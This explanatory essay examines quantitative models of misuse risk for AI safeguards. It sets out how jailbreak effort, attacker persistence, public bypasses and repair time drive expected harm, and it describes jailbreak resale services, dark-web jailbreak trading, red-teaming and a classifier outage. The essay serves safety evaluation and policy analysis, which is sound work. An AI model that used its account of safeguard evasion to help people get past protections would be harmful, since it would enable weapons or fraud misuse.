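Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts and D is the damage from each successful attempt. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the project, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. Experts estimate a, D and f(t), as well as the chance of success without the assistant. The estimate of how much the assistant's help would improve that chance is based on tests of the unguarded assistant.

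In the formula, safeguards add time. Suppose a novice who makes five requests a day to an unguarded assistant has a 10% chance of success after 250 requests, or 50 days. If evading safeguards for those 250 requests takes another 30 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same 10% chance. Fewer people persist for 80 days than for 50, so the expected harm falls.

The developer finally subtracts the expected harm in a world without its assistant, and compares the difference with its threshold. (The printed formula for that world uses the unguarded assistant's success curve. This must be a slip, because the paper's own definitions call for the curve without any assistant.)

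Red-teaming continues after release, and the developer gives itself a month to respond if the estimate is heading above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The method suits long weapons projects best, because someone who needs a few answers over a weekend would finish before the developer responded. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats to future work.

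### An invented example with 1,000 people

A smaller example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. It counts the people who get prohibited help rather than the harm they cause. It measures time in hours instead of weeks, so it resembles fraud or simple malware more than a weapons project.

Suppose 1,000 people a year want prohibited help from one model. They try for 2 hours on average before giving up, and their persistence follows an exponential distribution:

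share still trying after t hours = e^(−t ÷ 2)

If a bypass takes 10 minutes, about 920 people get through. If it takes 7 hours, about 30 do. Bans can be counted as extra time, as in the full method. If bans add 2 hours per person to the 7-hour bypass, the total is 9 hours and 11 people get through.

Without the bans, if a working bypass is public for a tenth of the year before the developer fixes it, the 100 people who try during that time all get through. So do 3% of the other 900, for a total of about 127. If a fifth of the 873 still blocked move to an unprotected model, another 175 get help. That brings the total to about 302, compared with the 30 of the original 1,000 who were persistent enough to find a bypass themselves.

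The table changes one number at a time, starting from 302.

| Change | People who get help | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bypass takes 14 hours instead of 7 | 281 | −21 |
| A public bypass works for a twentieth of the year instead of a tenth | 263 | −39 |
| A tenth of blocked people switch models instead of a fifth | 214 | −87 |
| People persist for 4 hours on average instead of 2 | 405 | +103 |

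Halving displacement prevents about four times as much misuse as doubling the effort of the first bypass, but only because the first bypass already takes 7 hours, which is enough to stop nearly everyone. With a 10-minute bypass and the same sharing and displacement, about 942 people would get help, so raising the effort from 10 minutes to 7 hours prevents far more misuse than any change in the table. A developer with weak safeguards should make them harder to break, while one with strong safeguards may gain more from faster repairs.

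The share of the year in which a bypass is public depends on how many become public and how long each takes to fix. Anthropic's first safeguards report for its weapons classifiers, published in 2025, put simple repairs at 1 to 10 days and deeper ones at weeks to months. Four public bypasses lasting nine days each, or one lasting five weeks, would fill about a tenth of the year. Anthropic forecast that a bypass would be public for a tenth to a fifth of the year, or less, so this example is within the range it was prepared for.

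The example probably exaggerates the effect of sharing, since it assumes that a public bypass takes no effort to use. In Anthropic's public contest, people who had answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one. If using the public bypass took three hours, about 49 people would get through before displacement, instead of 127. A finished tool that anyone can use would bring the number back up.

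Displacement raises the total, but the increase doesn't necessarily count against the developer. If the protected model didn't exist, a fifth of the 1,000 people would presumably still use the unprotected one and get help. Subtracting those 200 people, as the method does, leaves the developer responsible for about 102 of the 302. The developer could therefore meet its threshold while overall misuse stayed high.

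### Experts' hours and attackers' hours

Experts and criminals don't take the same time to jailbreak a model, but Clymer and colleagues need only a lower bound on the criminals' time. They therefore propose hiring red-teamers who are more skilled than the average novice, giving them at least as much access, and paying them for success. If experts take 7 hours, most novices should take longer.

That reply works for a single novice but is weaker for a crowd. Suppose a novice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a bypass in any hour of trying. If a thousand novices each try for 2 hours, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them finds a bypass, and that person can post it online. The proposal allows for this by letting the red team include bug-bounty participants, search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. A red team can still miss what a better one would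 find. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods are, and doubted that even the institute is near the limit.

The safety case also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, but other attackers matter for common crimes. In a later study of fraud, AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models and distinguished between non-technical individuals, skilled individuals and organised groups. A version of the uplift model for fraud would need a separate persistence curve for each type of attacker, and organised groups might persist for months.

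### One bypass with many users

Clymer and colleagues' assumption that each attempt is independent is unrealistic because criminal services give many users the same jailbreak. ThreatDown, a security company, examined a tool called Kriminal that resells mainstream models with a jailbreak wrapped around them, for about the price of a Netflix subscription. It mainly uses Grok, with Claude for long documents. A working wrapper of this kind works for every subscriber until a developer blocks it, and then they all lose access together. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes people offering jailbreaks for named models on Telegram and dark-web forums, although sellers' claims are poor evidence that the jailbreaks work.

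If the developer has estimated each person's chance of success correctly, dependence between attempts doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it does change how bad a bad year can be. In the example, a bypass that is public for a tenth of every year lets about 127 people through annually, before displacement. Suppose instead that no bypass becomes public in nine years out of ten, and one stays public throughout the tenth. The average is still about 127 a year, but 30 people get through in each of the first nine years and 1,000 in the tenth. The two cases are equal under a threshold for expected harm, but a police force or a hospital would not treat them as equal.

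The proposal partly addresses this by simulating a sudden universal jailbreak, in which all safeguards fail for everyone at once. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak's release doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. In the Grok episode, requests multiplied within days, which suggests that this assumption is wrong, at least for easy and well-publicised misuse.

The imaginary developer also pays people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic made a related argument about weapons in its February 2026 risk report. It considered a black-market purchase of a jailbreak unlikely, partly because every buyer would have to resist reporting the jailbreak for a bounty of up to $45,000. A service like Kriminal weakens that argument, because it can sell answers without showing customers the jailbreak they would need to report. But nobody has shown that such a service can get past Anthropic's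 weapons classifiers.

### How long people persist

Persistence is the hardest input to check. Clymer and colleagues propose surveying experts and choosing cautious values. They describe their own version as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn that combining many cautious assumptions could make developers "cry wolf" and restrict harmless products.

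The shape of the persistence curve can matter as much as average persistence. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people are casual and try for an hour on average, while 100 are committed and try for 11 hours on average. The overall average is still 2 hours, but a 7-hour bypass lets 54 people through instead of 30, and a 14-hour bypass lets 28 through instead of 1. With a committed minority, making a bypass harder to find keeps reducing the number of people who get through, even at difficulties where the simple exponential curve predicts that almost everyone has given up.

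Anthropic's contest suggests that such people exist. The four participants who answered every question each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. On the example's exponential curve, about one person in 15 million would try for 33 hours. The four were competing for prize money and had no fear of arrest, so they show that persistence depends on the reward, but they can't be used to estimate how long criminals would persist.

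A developer could check its own logs to see how long blocked users keep trying, but it can't tell someone who gave up from someone who moved to another AI model. Anthropic reported in February that it had "de-emphasized" the slower, after-the-fact monitoring of its weapons safeguards because the results hadn't been actionable enough. In 2025 it had described this monitoring as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks, which is one of the inputs to a model of expected misuse.

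The success curve is nearly as uncertain. In an Anthropic trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, and all participants made critical errors. This is useful evidence of uplift, but scores on two-day plans don't measure the chance of success after six months of work.

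### More useful models attract more attempts

The uplift model uses a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly. This is one of its six stated assumptions, "some of which are false". The proposed remedy is for the developer to make each assumption cautious, in this case by choosing a high number. In its post, AISI acknowledges that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will grow after release, and relies on continuous red-teaming to keep the estimate current. That testing would detect a new jailbreak but not an increase in the number of people who want one.

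The cyber-risk model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has this number change with AI's abilities. For one type of ransomware attack, the central estimates were about 12 attackers making 215 attempts each with the best AI of the time, and 18 attackers making 250 attempts each with an AI that had mastered the chosen tests. Language models supplied some of the estimates. Multiplied together, these figures imply about 72% more attempts. The ranges are very wide, from about 4 to 58 attackers for the less capable AI alone, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size. If attempts in the invented example grew by 72% and the safeguards stayed the same, the number of people who get help would rise from 302 to about 519.

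Usefulness probably affects persistence too. Someone may stop after an hour if they expect a mediocre script, but try all week if they expect a working intrusion. The formula, however, uses the same f(t) whether the assistant is strong, weak or absent. A developer that applied last year's persistence estimate to a much better model would underestimate the risk, even if its red-teamers had measured jailbreak effort perfectly.

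### What developers put in their risk reports

Developers were already taking up the idea of a safety case for misuse. A month before the proposal, Google DeepMind set out plans for two kinds of safety case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In one, the developer argues that a model can't do anything dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. In the other, the developer argues that the safeguards control what the model can do. A developer can make either argument without calculating expected harm.

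Anthropic's February 2026 report assesses the risk from known biological and chemical weapons qualitatively, without a persistence curve. It explains why an attacker is unlikely to get lasting help through routes such as a public jailbreak, a stolen credential or a series of harmless-looking questions. It still discusses several of the quantities in Clymer and colleagues' model. Anthropic had learned of no public universal jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers since May 2025, but fixing those it found privately had taken longer than it had hoped. It also committed to watching for changes in the number of potential attackers. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible", both for its own models and for a hypothetical industry in which every developer had similar models and practices. The second rating partly addresses displacement, but some developers have much weaker safeguards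 than it assumes.

The August report multiplies probabilities to estimate the risk from novel weapons made by well-resourced groups. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave each group a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. With ten such groups, the product runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range he reports. He thought some of the inputs were far too low, and asked how many groups and attempts there would be. The calculation doesn't include the time needed to break a safeguard, so red-team results could affect the answer only if somebody used them to adjust the chance of success.

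He also questioned Anthropic's assumption, which Clymer and colleagues largely share, that dangerous projects need months of help. A group might be stuck on one problem that a single good answer could solve. In that case, the relevant effort is the time it takes to get the first useful answer, which is usually much shorter than the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks grades each bypass instead of predicting total misuse, so it does not estimate persistence. According to SecurityBrief UK, the highest grade, CJS-4, would go to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

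All of these methods depend on the safeguards being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors giving feedback on its models. There were about 50,000 of these contractors, according to thezvi. There is no public sign that any of them sought a weapon, but evading the classifiers would have taken them no time, regardless of how long it took red-teamers.

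In February, while those filters were still off, Anthropic had written that it would treat a classifier outage as worse than a public universal jailbreak, and that it expected outages to be rare. By August it rated the risk from these weapons as low instead of very low. Clymer and colleagues include a claim that safeguards will stay in place, but they support it with the developer's own commitments and outsiders' inability to remove the safeguards. Neither would have prevented this mistake. Anthropic was already sending identical test requests through its own platform and those of Amazon and Google to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each, but the classifiers skipped the contractors' traffic because it carried an "internal use" flag.
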